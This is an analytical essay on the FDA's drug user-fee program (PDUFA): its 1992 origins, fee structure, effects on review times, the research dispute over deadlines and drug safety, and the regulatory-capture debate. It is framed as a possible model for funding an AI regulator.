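# The FDA's Drug User Fees as a Model for Funding AI Regulators

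## The 1992 law: drug companies pay for reviews and the FDA accepts deadlines

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), drug companies in the United States have paid much of the cost of the government's reviews of their products. In return for their fees, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to deadlines for its reviews. Some writers on AI policy propose funding an AI regulator in much the same way, which raises the question of whether such an agency could take its budget from the firms it regulates without coming to serve them.

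A user fee is a payment to a government agency for a specific service the payer receives, here the review of a drug application. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole class of firms, whether or not they ask the regulator for anything. The FDA's tobacco charges come close to a levy, though they are officially called user fees. According to the FDA's *User Fees Explained*, manufacturers and importers owe them partly in proportion to market share, and the program never expires. Appropriations are money that Congress grants an agency from general taxation. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

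Under PDUFA, companies pay fees, the FDA accepts deadlines tied to that money, and the companies help negotiate the terms. A legislature could adopt any of these without the others, though people tend to argue about PDUFA as if it were one thing.

### Why both sides dropped their opposition

The FDA had resisted user fees since the 1950s, according to *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, an FDA history of the fees by Woodcock and Junod. It consistently argued that drug review protects the public, so the public should pay for it. An internal study in 1983 also raised the risk of capture, concluding that a fee fund would make the agency "very dependent on the collection of these user charges" and that companies would exert more influence over reviews once they were paying substantially for them.

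The drug companies had a different objection, that their fees would reduce the federal deficit without adding any reviewers. From 1985, the Reagan administration's budgets regularly proposed fees as a replacement for appropriations. Congress refused every year and restored the money, sometimes so late that FDA employees received letters warning of layoffs. Senator Ted Kennedy, one of the firmest opponents, feared that the industry would gain control of the agency.

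Meanwhile, an FDA division might take years to start reviewing an application, then set it aside while another group finished its part. One office had 66 people and two computers in 1989. Companies added to the delays by filing incomplete applications to start the review period sooner, with blank pages for the results of studies still running. ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from the US health department's policy office, attributes the delays mainly to limited budgets. The AIDS epidemic then drew public attention to the harm caused by delays. Protesters carried tombstones to FDA headquarters, and patients with fatal diseases made clear that they would accept more risk for earlier access.

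Woodcock and Junod's FDA sources credit Gerald Mossinghoff with breaking the deadlock. He led the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the drug companies' trade body, and had come from the Patent Office, which was funded entirely by application fees. His association set four conditions for supporting the fees: they had to supplement appropriations, fund only the review of drugs and biologics (vaccines and other products made from living material), be reasonable in size, and be part of a long-term commitment to change the review process. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, says that under this commitment the FDA was to "meet specific drug review target goals".

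Drug companies stood to gain from the deal because approval even one month sooner would save them more than the fee cost. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (1992), a law firm's memo to clients, reported in October that FDA Commissioner David Kessler expected the new money to cut approval times from 20 months to 12 for most drugs and from 11 to six for breakthrough drugs. Kennedy came to believe that delay itself harmed patients. President George H. W. Bush, who had promised no new taxes, signed the bill on October 29, 1992, days before the election.

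### The terms

Companies paid in three ways, on a schedule that the U.S. Congress' *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* fixed for five years.

| Fee | Fiscal 1993 | Fiscal 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Per application with clinical data | $100,000 | $233,000 |
| Per manufacturing site, yearly | $60,000 | $138,000 |
| Per marketed product, yearly | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Planned total revenue | $36 million | $84 million |

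Each type of fee was meant to raise a third of the total. The yearly fees gave the FDA an income it could plan around, since applications arrive unevenly. An applicant paid half the application fee on filing and the other half after the FDA sent its decision letter, whatever the decision. The agency would not accept an application from a company that owed it money. Firms with fewer than 500 employees and no drug yet on the market paid only half the application fee, due a year after filing.

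The yearly charges look rather like a tax. The House Ways and Means Committee worried about imposing a "tax" instead of a "fee for service", according to lawyers at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara. Congress therefore limited the charges to companies with an application or a supplement (a request to change an approved drug) pending after September 1, 1992. This distinction was weak, since even a request for a minor manufacturing change triggered the charge, and it has since become weaker. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* describes the fees as pooled and "not a fee for service", with 80% of target revenue coming from yearly charges on approved products and 20% from applications. A company with a drug on the market now generally owes money every year, even if it files nothing, so the program's funding is closer to a tax than the name "user fee"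 suggests.

To protect appropriations, Congress attached two conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) calls "triggers". After the first year, the FDA could charge fees only if its appropriation for salaries and expenses, excluding the fees, at least matched the 1992 figure, adjusted for inflation. The fees could pay only for drug review costs above the adjusted 1992 level, so the agency had to keep spending taxpayers' money on reviews. These conditions made the fees depend on continued public funding, which reversed the logic of the Reagan budgets.

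The floor is low, though. Its base year is now 1997, and for fiscal 2025 it was $1.59 billion, while Congress appropriated $3.52 billion. Congress could have cut the FDA's public funding by more than half without endangering the fees. The floor for drug review alone was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million of public money on drug review that year, along with $1.36 billion in fees. The rule therefore prevents fees from replacing public money entirely, but it doesn't limit the industry's share, which has grown with the later renewals.

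The law also restricted how the FDA could spend the fees. They could pay for reviewers' salaries, computers, office space and inspections of factories named in pending applications, but not for food regulation, work on generic drugs or safety monitoring of drugs already on the market. The authority to collect fees would lapse after five years, on October 1, 1997, unless Congress renewed it. Until then, the FDA had to report to Congress every year on its progress towards its goals.

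Kessler set out the goals in letters to two committee chairmen in September 1992, and the law refers to the letters but doesn't include the goals themselves. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported in 1992 that the drug companies' association had asked for the faster rate of approvals to appear in the bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress had no say in preparing the goals. Kessler's letters were the first version of what people now call the commitment letter, a list of the FDA's performance goals for the next five years that the agency and industry negotiate before each renewal.

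The FDA's *PDUFA Performance Goals, FY 1993* called for the agency to review 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard applications within 12 by fiscal 1997. Priority drugs are those the FDA expects to be a significant advance on existing treatments. For applications filed in fiscal 1994, the goal was only 55% within 12 months, and the FDA reported in 1995 that it had managed 93%. Woodcock and Junod write that the agency had already met the first year's goal the year before, and that its baseline performance never came up in the talks. The 1997 renewal cut the standard deadline to 10 months in stages. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures* kept the 12-month deadline for fiscal 1998, and the agency's goal for fiscal 2002 was to review 90% of standard applications within 10 months.

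The deadlines govern only when the FDA acts on an application. By the goal date, the agency must issue an "action", a letter that either approves the drug or lists what is wrong with the application. Either letter meets the goal if it is sent on time and misses it if sent even a day late. If a review needs more time, the FDA's stated policy is to keep working past the goal date, and the 90% target leaves room for that. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* adds that no law requires the agency to meet the deadlines, but that Congress has linked renewal of the fees to its record. The later dispute over drug safety depends on whether this pressure changes reviewers' decisions, which is an empirical question.

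The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists an application fee of $4,600,753 for fiscal 2027, slightly down from $4,682,003 the year before. The 2027 fee is 46 times the first one, while consumer prices have somewhat more than doubled over the same period.

### What happened to review times

Reviews became much faster, though the size of the gain depends on the starting point. Published figures differ because they cover different years and some are averages while others are medians. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) has the fullest data, drawn from FDA records of 662 approved drugs. Olson (2002) tracked new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient is new to the US market.

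| Source | Starting point | What it measures | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF Health News | 33 months | Average review time, 1991 | 19 months (2001) |
| Olson | about 30 months | Mean, submission to approval, 1980s to 1992 | under 12 months six years after fees began, then somewhat higher |
| ASPE | 29 months | Average review time, late 1980s | none given |
| Berndt and colleagues | 28.2 months (median 23.8) | Mean, filing to approval, 1987–1992 | 16.1 months (median 12.3), 1997–2002 |
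| Woodcock and Junod | 27 months | Median time to approval, standard drugs, 1993 | 14.8 months (1997) |

The time to approval fell by roughly 40 to 50%. That time includes the months a company spends answering the FDA's objections, while the deadlines govern only the FDA's part. Under the first version of PDUFA, the agency generally met its goals, yet Berndt and colleagues found that just 14% of the standard drugs in their data were approved within 12 months, and 22% of the priority drugs within six.

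Olson reports that the share of applications ending in approval also rose, from about 66% before the law to about 80% for those filed in 1993–1995. The rise was smaller for new molecular entities, from 76% to 81%. These increases could mean that companies were sending in better applications, since the FDA had begun to insist on complete ones, or that the agency had become easier to satisfy.

### Staff or incentives?

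Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and Fendrick (2003) examined 843 applications filed between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. Their paper in *Health Affairs* attributes most of the faster reviews to funding, and finds that the amount mattered much more than the source. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's summary of the work, *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), federal money had already been paying for rapid staff growth for about five years before the law took effect. Fendrick advised, "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people."

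That headline overstates the result. The FDA hired nearly 600 reviewers to meet its PDUFA goals, so if staff numbers explain the speed-up, the fees still paid for a good part of it. The study does undercut the idea that industry money works differently from tax money. Olson's figures allow a rough check on the size of the effect. They show that staff at the FDA's drug center rose by 372 between 1992 and 2000. At 3.3 months per hundred staff, that increase predicts a fall of about 12 months, almost exactly the drop in the mean that Berndt and colleagues recorded. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Carpenter and colleagues estimated their rate partly from the same years and may have counted staff differently.

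Olson disagrees that resources were the bottleneck, because earlier budget increases did little to shorten reviews. Between 1971 and 1992, reviews tended to be longer in years with more staff, and the relationship reversed only afterwards. After controlling for staff, budget and workload, she still finds that the reform cut review times by 34 to 35%. She attributes this to the program's five-year expiry. The drug center received most of the fee money and would lose it if Congress didn't renew the program, so its managers had a strong reason to meet the goals, and the annual reports showed publicly whether they had.

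Her best evidence may be that a 1962 law had already given the FDA 180 days to review each application. The agency seldom if ever met that deadline, and it faced no consequences for missing it. The statistical estimate is weaker support because it rests on 28 yearly averages and a single before-and-after variable, which also picks up the effects of whatever else changed at the FDA after 1992. Woodcock and Junod describe many such changes, including new project managers who tracked every application, a rule that reviewers list all of an application's deficiencies at once, and desktop computers that replaced retyping hundred-page documents. They credit managed review and a doubled review staff together.

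Berndt and colleagues take a middle position, crediting PDUFA with about 60% of the decline in average approval times between 1991 and 2002, most of it before 1997. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before 1992. Berndt and colleagues calculate that the average would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002 if that trend had continued, but it fell to 14.2. Their model has no measure of staffing, so it cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the deadlines.

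Evidence from 2025 complicates the staffing account. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, in which the consultancy The FDA Group summarizes reporting by Endpoints News, describes how review times mostly held steady even though a very large number of staff left. Olson's account would predict roughly this result for an agency whose deadlines remained in place. But one year is a short test, and backlogs can take longer to appear.

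Results from both camps count against the narrower suspicion that an individual company could buy itself a faster review. Fendrick told HealthDay in *Drug Company Fees to FDA Don't Buy Special Treatment* (2003) that his team saw no evidence of preferential treatment. Olson found that larger and more experienced companies got faster reviews in 1990–1992, but that this advantage had disappeared among drugs approved in 1993–1995. These results have little bearing on whether the industry as a whole captured the FDA, because comparing companies cannot detect a favor done to all of them.

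Olson concedes that the features that made the FDA faster could also create a conflict of interest. Her mechanism doesn't require company money, since Congress could attach goals, reports and an expiry date to an appropriation. But in 1992 the companies were offering to pay for reviewers in exchange for deadlines.

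## The dispute over drug safety, 2002 to 2024

The 1992 law, PDUFA, could have made new drugs either safer or more dangerous, because it both shortened reviews and paid for more reviewers. Grabowski and Wang describe these opposing effects in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008). Shortening a review without adding reviewers leaves more risks undiscovered, but a larger staff should find more of them in the same amount of time. Data are needed to determine which effect was larger.

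Olson began the empirical dispute in 2002, when she found that shorter reviews between 1990 and 1995 were associated with more reports of serious drug reactions. Concern grew after 2004, when Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Researchers have mostly measured safety in two ways. Some count the adverse reactions that doctors, patients and companies report to the FDA. Others count the FDA's later corrections, mainly withdrawals of drugs for safety reasons and new black-box warnings, the most serious warnings the agency puts on a label. A black-box warning added after approval is a rough sign that reviewers missed something.

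### The 2008 study and its correction

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn made the best-known case against the deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They examined 313 new molecular entities and found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times. They then compared the drugs' safety records after approval using odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. For drugs approved just before the deadline, the odds ratio was 5.5 for a safety-based withdrawal and 4.4 for a new black-box warning.

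These large effects rest on very few drugs. In the study's table, 14 of the 97 drugs approved near a deadline later had a serious safety problem, against 7 of the other 216, which gives a crude odds ratio of about 5.0. Because only 21 drugs had problems, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 2 to 13. If four of the 14 drugs with problems had belonged in the other group, the ratio would be 2.3 and no longer statistically significant.

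The FDA disputed the data. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple replied for the agency with different counts, which showed no significant difference between the two groups. Carpenter conceded some of the errors. He admitted in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008) that he had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA "missed a whole bunch" too. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo.

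In the corrected data, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had a serious problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is a crude odds ratio of about 3.4, and the authors' reanalysis gave ratios from 2.1 to 3.6. Most of the change came from the comparison group, where the number of drugs with serious problems rose from seven to about 11. The association was smaller after the correction but remained, and it still depended on about two dozen drugs with serious problems.

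*News Briefs*, a column for clinicians, reports that drugs approved near the deadline did worse than both those approved faster and those that missed it. This pattern fits rushed reviews better than another explanation, that difficult drugs keep reviewers busy until the deadline and are more dangerous anyway. If difficulty were the cause, the drugs that missed the deadline should have done worst, because they should be the hardest to review, although they also benefited from extra scrutiny.

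### The 2012 study

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), repeated the analysis with more years of data. They first used 1,034 new molecular entities approved between 1950 and 2008 to test whether the deadlines changed the timing of approvals. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. For priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, this chance after 1992 was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the law showed no such peak.

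For standard drugs, approvals peaked at 12 months under the first version of PDUFA and at 10 months after the 1997 renewal. The peak moved with the deadline, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

The evidence on safety is much less precise. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety-based withdrawal. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Drugs approved near the deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, and also tested matched pairs of similar drugs. They acknowledge that a study of this kind can't rule out other differences between the groups.

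Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles a drug's label and consults outside advisers. In 2003, the health department's inspector general reported concerns that the deadlines led staff to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". A rushed label can leave out a warning or recommend an unsafe dose even if approving the drug was right. The researchers also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. For drugs approved in the final two months, the drop was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

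Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, offer a theory of why this would happen. In their model, a regulator watches evidence about a drug accumulate and chooses between approving it and waiting. If *s* is the regulator's initial uncertainty about the drug's quality and *σ²* is the noise in the evidence, the uncertainty left after time *t* is

*V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)*

In the model, uncertainty falls as the review goes on, so waiting has value. A bonus for meeting a deadline gives the regulator a reason not to wait, which leads it to approve some drugs on weaker evidence. Larger bonuses lead to more mistaken approvals, and the increase is often more than proportional. The model fits the FDA imperfectly, because the agency can also meet its deadline without approving the drug. Deadlines cause bad approvals only if reviewers who are short of time tend to approve.

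Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the 2012 result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They write that the data contain "several clear errors" and that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they find that the link between deadlines and safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the FDA's 2008 reply, so the paper again gives the agency's side and is not an independent check. Carpenter's team doesn't appear to have published a response.

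The deadlines' effect on timing is well established, but their effect on safety is uncertain. The safety estimates rest on so few events that recoding a few drugs can easily overturn them, and a null result from the same data is not strong evidence of safety.

### Short reviews or looming deadlines?

Olson's later work points to a different cause, faster review. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied reports of serious reactions instead of withdrawals and warnings, which gave her far more events to analyze. AHRQ, the US health research agency that helped fund the study, summarized the results in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. The 310 drugs in her analysis, approved between 1990 and 2001, had 96,751 serious reactions reported within two years of approval, including 17,797 that ended in death. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more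 serious reactions and 11% more deaths. For the average drug, 12% is about 37 additional reports over two years.

Once Olson controlled for the speed of review, whether a drug was submitted under the user-fee program made little difference to its safety. Her results therefore give no sign that industry money made drugs more dangerous, except by paying for faster reviews. An agency that reached the same speed with tax money would presumably have run the same risk.

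Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found nearly the reverse. In their data, drugs approved close to the deadline were more likely to have later safety problems, but the length of the review did not predict those problems. The two results suggest different remedies. If short reviews are dangerous, the FDA needs more time for each drug. If the danger comes from rushing to meet deadlines, the agency could keep its average speed and make the deadlines more flexible.

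The results may be compatible, since the studies compared different things. Olson's sample includes drugs from 1990 to 1992, whose reviews averaged 31 months, and drugs from 1996 onwards, whose reviews averaged under 17. The deadline studies compare drugs approved after 1992 with one another, so review length varied less in their samples. An extra month of review might also prevent many ordinary reactions without changing the chance that a drug is withdrawn.

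Grabowski and Wang found no significant link between review time and reported adverse reactions among 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002. The one exception was a link to deaths in one version of their model, which they suspect was due to a few unusual drugs. Drugs first sold abroad had fewer reported reactions in the United States. A 12-month lead in other countries was associated with about 20 fewer serious reports a year, presumably because American regulators and doctors could learn from foreign patients. If so, some of the danger of fast review comes from being the first country to use a drug.

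Grabowski and Wang attribute their disagreement with Olson's 2002 paper mainly to their controls for foreign launches and for black-box warnings present at approval. Those controls can't explain their disagreement with her 2008 paper, which includes both. The results also differ less than they appear to. In the version of Grabowski and Wang's model that assumes each month of review has the same effect, cutting review time by 10 months would raise serious reports by about 6%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% fewer to 15% more. Olson's estimate of 12% is within that range. Their data are too noisy to reliably detect an effect as large as the one she found, so their null result doesn't refute hers.

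Both studies depend on voluntary reports, which miss most reactions and may miss a larger share for some drugs than for others. For example, doctors may be quicker to report a problem with an unfamiliar medicine.

### Before and after 1992

A simpler approach is to compare drugs from before and after the law. Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the proportion of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had not changed, and the FDA and the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development reported similar results that year. Because withdrawals are rare, these findings are stronger evidence against a large rise than a moderate one. Only 12 of the 293 drugs in Grabowski and Wang's study were withdrawn.

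*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), a study in *Health Affairs*, counted new black-box warnings as well as withdrawals. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, it found 26.7 warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it. The study could not establish that the law caused the difference. Better detection of side effects would also have produced more warnings for the later drugs.

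Their data show why the earlier studies had so few black-box warnings to analyze. According to The Hospitalist, half of all such warnings appeared only after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. When Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published in 2008, most of the drugs in their sample had been on sale for less than 12 years.

### Rushing without a formal deadline

Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that almost 19% of the drug approvals they collected from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea fell in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also clustered in the last 10 days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

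The FDA's official targets can't easily explain this, because the agency's fiscal year ends in September and each drug's deadline depends on when the company applied. Cohen and colleagues checked whether companies timed their applications to fall due in December and found no sign of it. They conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break.

The December drugs later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. With the fullest set of controls, the European estimate is statistically strong, while the American one narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. December drugs were no more novel than others, which counts against the idea that regulators leave the hard cases until the end of the year.

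Cohen and colleagues suggest that a hurried regulator might approve a drug instead of rejecting it because approvals count visibly as output, and the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. Rejections bring immediate complaints from companies and patients. If Cohen and colleagues are right, abolishing PDUFA's deadlines would remove one source of rushing but leave another in place. They propose reviewing some drugs approved in busy periods a second time before the drugs go on sale.

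### Did the benefits outweigh the harm?

Patients also gain from getting good drugs sooner, so more adverse reactions don't by themselves make the program a mistake. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the first two versions of PDUFA and later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most 56,000 years of life. In the version they published in 2008, they estimated the program's total gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion.

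A higher estimate of deaths from Vioxx could reverse that conclusion. Philipson and colleagues used voluntary reports to the FDA to estimate that the drug had caused 1,349 deaths. The FDA warns against using these reports to work out how common a side effect is. Graham and colleagues (2005) instead compared patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers, all at Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California. Scaled up to national prescriptions, their results imply 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, of which 44% were fatal. A 2024 recalculation put these figures into the cost-benefit estimate and kept the assumption that each death meant 16.2 lost years of life.

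| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks caused by Vioxx | 88,000 | 140,000 |
| Deaths (44%) | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost (deaths × 16.2) | 627,264 | 997,920 |
| Value of the loss | $32 billion | $232 billion |
| Net loss after a $31 billion gain | $1 billion | $201 billion |

At the low end, 38,720 deaths at 16.2 years each come to 627,264 life-years, at least twice what Philipson and colleagues estimated the whole program had saved. The dollar range is much wider than the range of deaths because it also depends on whether a year of life is valued at $100,000 or $300,000 and on the discount rate for future years. Both ends of the dollar range are calculated after subtracting the most favorable estimate of PDUFA's benefits.

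The death toll is disputed. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, said it came from "a mathematical model that is made up". The toll also leaves out any good the drug did. The economist Craig Garthwaite points out in Kellogg Insight's *Balancing Medical Risks with Financial Needs* that Vioxx may have been the only effective painkiller for some people, and that ibuprofen kills people too.

More seriously, the recalculation attributes all of Vioxx's harm to PDUFA, though the FDA might well have approved the drug without the program. It should count only the share of the harm that PDUFA caused. At the low estimate of $32 billion in harm, PDUFA would have to have caused at least 43% of it to cancel even the smallest estimated gain of $14 billion. At the high estimate of $232 billion, 6% would be enough.

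Suppose the only effect of a slower review had been to delay Vioxx by 10 months. The drug was on sale for about five years, so if sales were steady, the delay would have prevented roughly a sixth of the harm. That sixth is worth $5 billion on the low estimate and $39 billion on the high one. PDUFA's estimated gains are well above $5 billion, but even the largest estimate is below $39 billion.

The share could be higher if the deadline affected the decision itself. Vioxx is on the *News Briefs* list of drugs that the FDA approved at the deadline. If the corrected odds ratios of 2.1 to 3.6 reflect cause and effect, the deadlines would account for roughly half to three-quarters of the serious safety problems among such drugs, but if Schick and colleagues are right, the deadlines would account for none. Any judgment of the program's net benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the deadlines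 caused safety problems, which is still disputed, and on Vioxx, which millions of people took.

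## The capture charge and the renewals, 1997 to 2026

Critics of PDUFA also object that paying for drug review gives companies a say in how the FDA carries it out. Companies have that say mainly when the law comes up for renewal. Congress has renewed the fees six times since 1992, and the current version, PDUFA VII, expires on September 30, 2027.

### How a renewal works

The U.S. Code's *Reauthorization; reporting requirements* sets out the steps for renewing the fees. The FDA first holds a public meeting and takes written comments. It then negotiates a new commitment letter with the industry. Two trade groups, PhRMA and BIO, represent the companies, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Once the two sides agree, the FDA publishes the result, takes comments for 30 days, holds another public meeting and sends its final recommendations to Congress. The recommendations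 for the next renewal are due by January 15, 2027. Congress then has to pass a bill, because the agreement alone doesn't authorize the agency to collect money.

Patient and consumer groups have a right to be consulted, but they don't take part in the negotiations. The FDA must meet them at least once a month during the talks. It must also publish minutes of every session with industry within 30 days, including each side's substantive proposals and any serious disagreements. Before December 2022, it could withhold the minutes until it was ready to send its recommendations to Congress. After the final round of public comments, the FDA has to revise the deal only "as necessary".

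FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 meetings with industry between November 4, 2025 and January 8, 2026, and three with public groups over about the same period. The count exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the industry talks ran in parallel subgroups on finance, manufacturing, safety and other subjects. But the public groups had to cover all these subjects in one meeting a month.

Their seventh and last meeting, on May 20, 2026, lasted half an hour and came after the negotiations had ended. According to the FDA's minutes (2026), participants asked whether the agency would publish its proposed changes to the law as well as the commitment letter. FDA staff said this would depart from past practice but agreed to consider it.

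### Why the expiry date gives companies leverage

If Congress misses the deadline, the FDA loses the money that pays many of its reviewers. This nearly happened in 2022. Two months before the fees expired, Commissioner Robert Califf told staff that leftover fee money would last about five weeks into the new fiscal year (Al-Faruque, 2022, *Califf seeking Congressional assurance user fees won’t run out*). The agency must give fee-funded employees 60 days' notice of possible layoffs, so it had to consider sending notices while Congress was still arguing. Califf also worried about losing recruits. Lawmakers made a deal four days before the deadline, and to get it, Democrats gave up the major reforms they had wanted to attach (Al-Faruque, 2022, *Lawmakers attach user fees to CR, plan to revisit riders after mid-terms*).

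The FDA therefore needs a new agreement that the companies support every five years. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, examined the effects in 2006. The institute concluded in the National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* that if the FDA's drug center kept missing its deadlines, the industry would push for changes to the fees or other terms in the next round. Some employees told the institute they knew that their colleagues' jobs depended on keeping the companies satisfied.

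A lapse would also hurt companies, since slower reviews delay their sales. For this reason, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) urges Congress to act well before the deadline. A threat by companies to let the program die is therefore not very credible. They are more likely to use their leverage to influence particular terms, and Congress has little time to rewrite a deal that both the FDA and the industry have accepted.

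In 2005 Zelenay, whom the institute cites, proposed abolishing the fees' expiry date to weaken the industry's bargaining position. Congress set no expiry date for the tobacco fees. But Olson credits the expiry date with making the FDA meet its deadlines. If she is right, permanent fees would reduce the companies' leverage but also the FDA's incentive to work quickly.

### What the renewals changed

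The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2013) covers the fees under the first five versions of the law. Its percentages are for the FDA's whole human drugs program, which includes work beyond reviewing applications.

| Version | Fiscal year | Fees as share of program | New uses of the fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDUFA I | 1994 | 9.7% | Review of applications |
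| PDUFA II | 1998 | 24.0% | Work during clinical trials |
| PDUFA III | 2003 | 32.1% | Work before human trials, and safety monitoring for up to three years after approval |
| PDUFA IV | 2008 | 48.0% | Safety monitoring without a time limit |
| PDUFA V | 2013 | 62.0% | None |

The share was about 52% in 2012, and the jump in 2013 is probably too large. The table behind it lists $779 million in drug company fees, but PDUFA V set that year's total at $693 million. The difference may come from separate fees on generic drugs, which Congress introduced at the same time.

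Fees grew roughly 14-fold between 1994 and 2008, while appropriations for the program rose by 65%, not much more than inflation. Appropriations fell from $215 million to $200 million between 1994 and 1998. The industry's share thus rose mostly because Congress paid for the program's growth with fees. ASPE puts the share at 66% for fiscal 2022, counting user fees of every kind. For drug review alone, it was about 77% of spending in fiscal 2025.

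The ban on using fees to monitor drugs already on sale lasted until 2002, when PDUFA III relaxed it for newly approved drugs. Between 1996 and 2004, fee-funded staff working on new drug review rose from 600 to 1,320, while the office that monitored drugs after approval grew from 52 people to 90. According to the National Academies, the growth in staff served mainly to shorten reviews and improve related work, such as meetings with companies.

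This is good evidence that the fees changed the agency's priorities, though that didn't require any reviewer to favor a company. The companies paid for faster reviews, the law restricted the money to that purpose, and appropriations didn't grow enough to make up the difference in the agency's other work. The institute was most troubled by the restrictions on how the agency could spend the money, and had no objection in principle to performance goals.

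After Vioxx, Congress used the 2007 renewal to correct the imbalance. PDUFA IV removed the three-year limit on safety monitoring and added $225 million in fees for safety work over five years. The larger act that contained it gave the FDA new powers over drugs already on the market, allowing it to require further studies, order label changes, and demand a plan to control a drug's risks, for example by restricting who may prescribe it. The act also wrote the renewal procedure into law, including the duty to consult patient and consumer groups.

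The Institute of Medicine had wanted taxpayers to fund the new safety work. It also suggested alternatives, such as a tax of ten cents per prescription, which would have raised more than $100 million a year. Congress chose fees instead, which made safety monitoring less neglected but more dependent on the industry. PDUFA IV included a clause that allowed fees to fall in 2009 and 2010 if appropriations rose above their 2008 level, but the 2012 renewal dropped it.

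### Three kinds of capture

People who call the FDA captured may mean that it depends on drug companies' money, that the companies influence its goals and procedures, or that its staff hope to work for them later. The evidence differs a lot from one charge to another.

If dependence on fees made reviewers lenient, approval standards should have fallen as the industry's share rose, even after allowing for changes in staffing and speed. The evidence for this is thin. Olson's safety results gave no sign of it, and the studies of review times found no favoritism towards particular companies. Fees paid for 66% of the FDA's drugs program in fiscal 2022, 43% of its biologics program and 35% of its device program, but differences in approval rates between them would be hard to interpret because the programs review different products and devices come under different rules. Some employees' worries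 about their colleagues' jobs are evidence of pressure, but not of changed decisions. Other employees told the Institute of Medicine that the source of their salaries had no effect on their daily work.

The evidence that companies influence goals and procedures is much stronger, partly because the law includes them in the negotiations. To count as capture, that influence would have to produce a pattern of concessions that the FDA would not have made on the merits, or that benefited companies at patients' expense. In *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding*, Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2017) trace the program from its first version to its sixth and raise concerns about the industry's role in shaping it. Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) go further in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act: Much More Than User Fees*, arguing that the renewal laws have weakened standards of evidence, shortened approval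 times and given companies a larger part in the FDA's decisions.

The 1997 renewal illustrates their point, because the act that contained it also confirmed that the FDA could approve a drug on the basis of one good clinical trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two trials it had usually expected. It's harder to tell how much the fees contributed to this change. As the National Academies point out, companies lobby Congress whether or not they fund the regulator. Bills that must pass also attract amendments from all sides, and the act that renewed the fees in 2007 made safety rules tougher.

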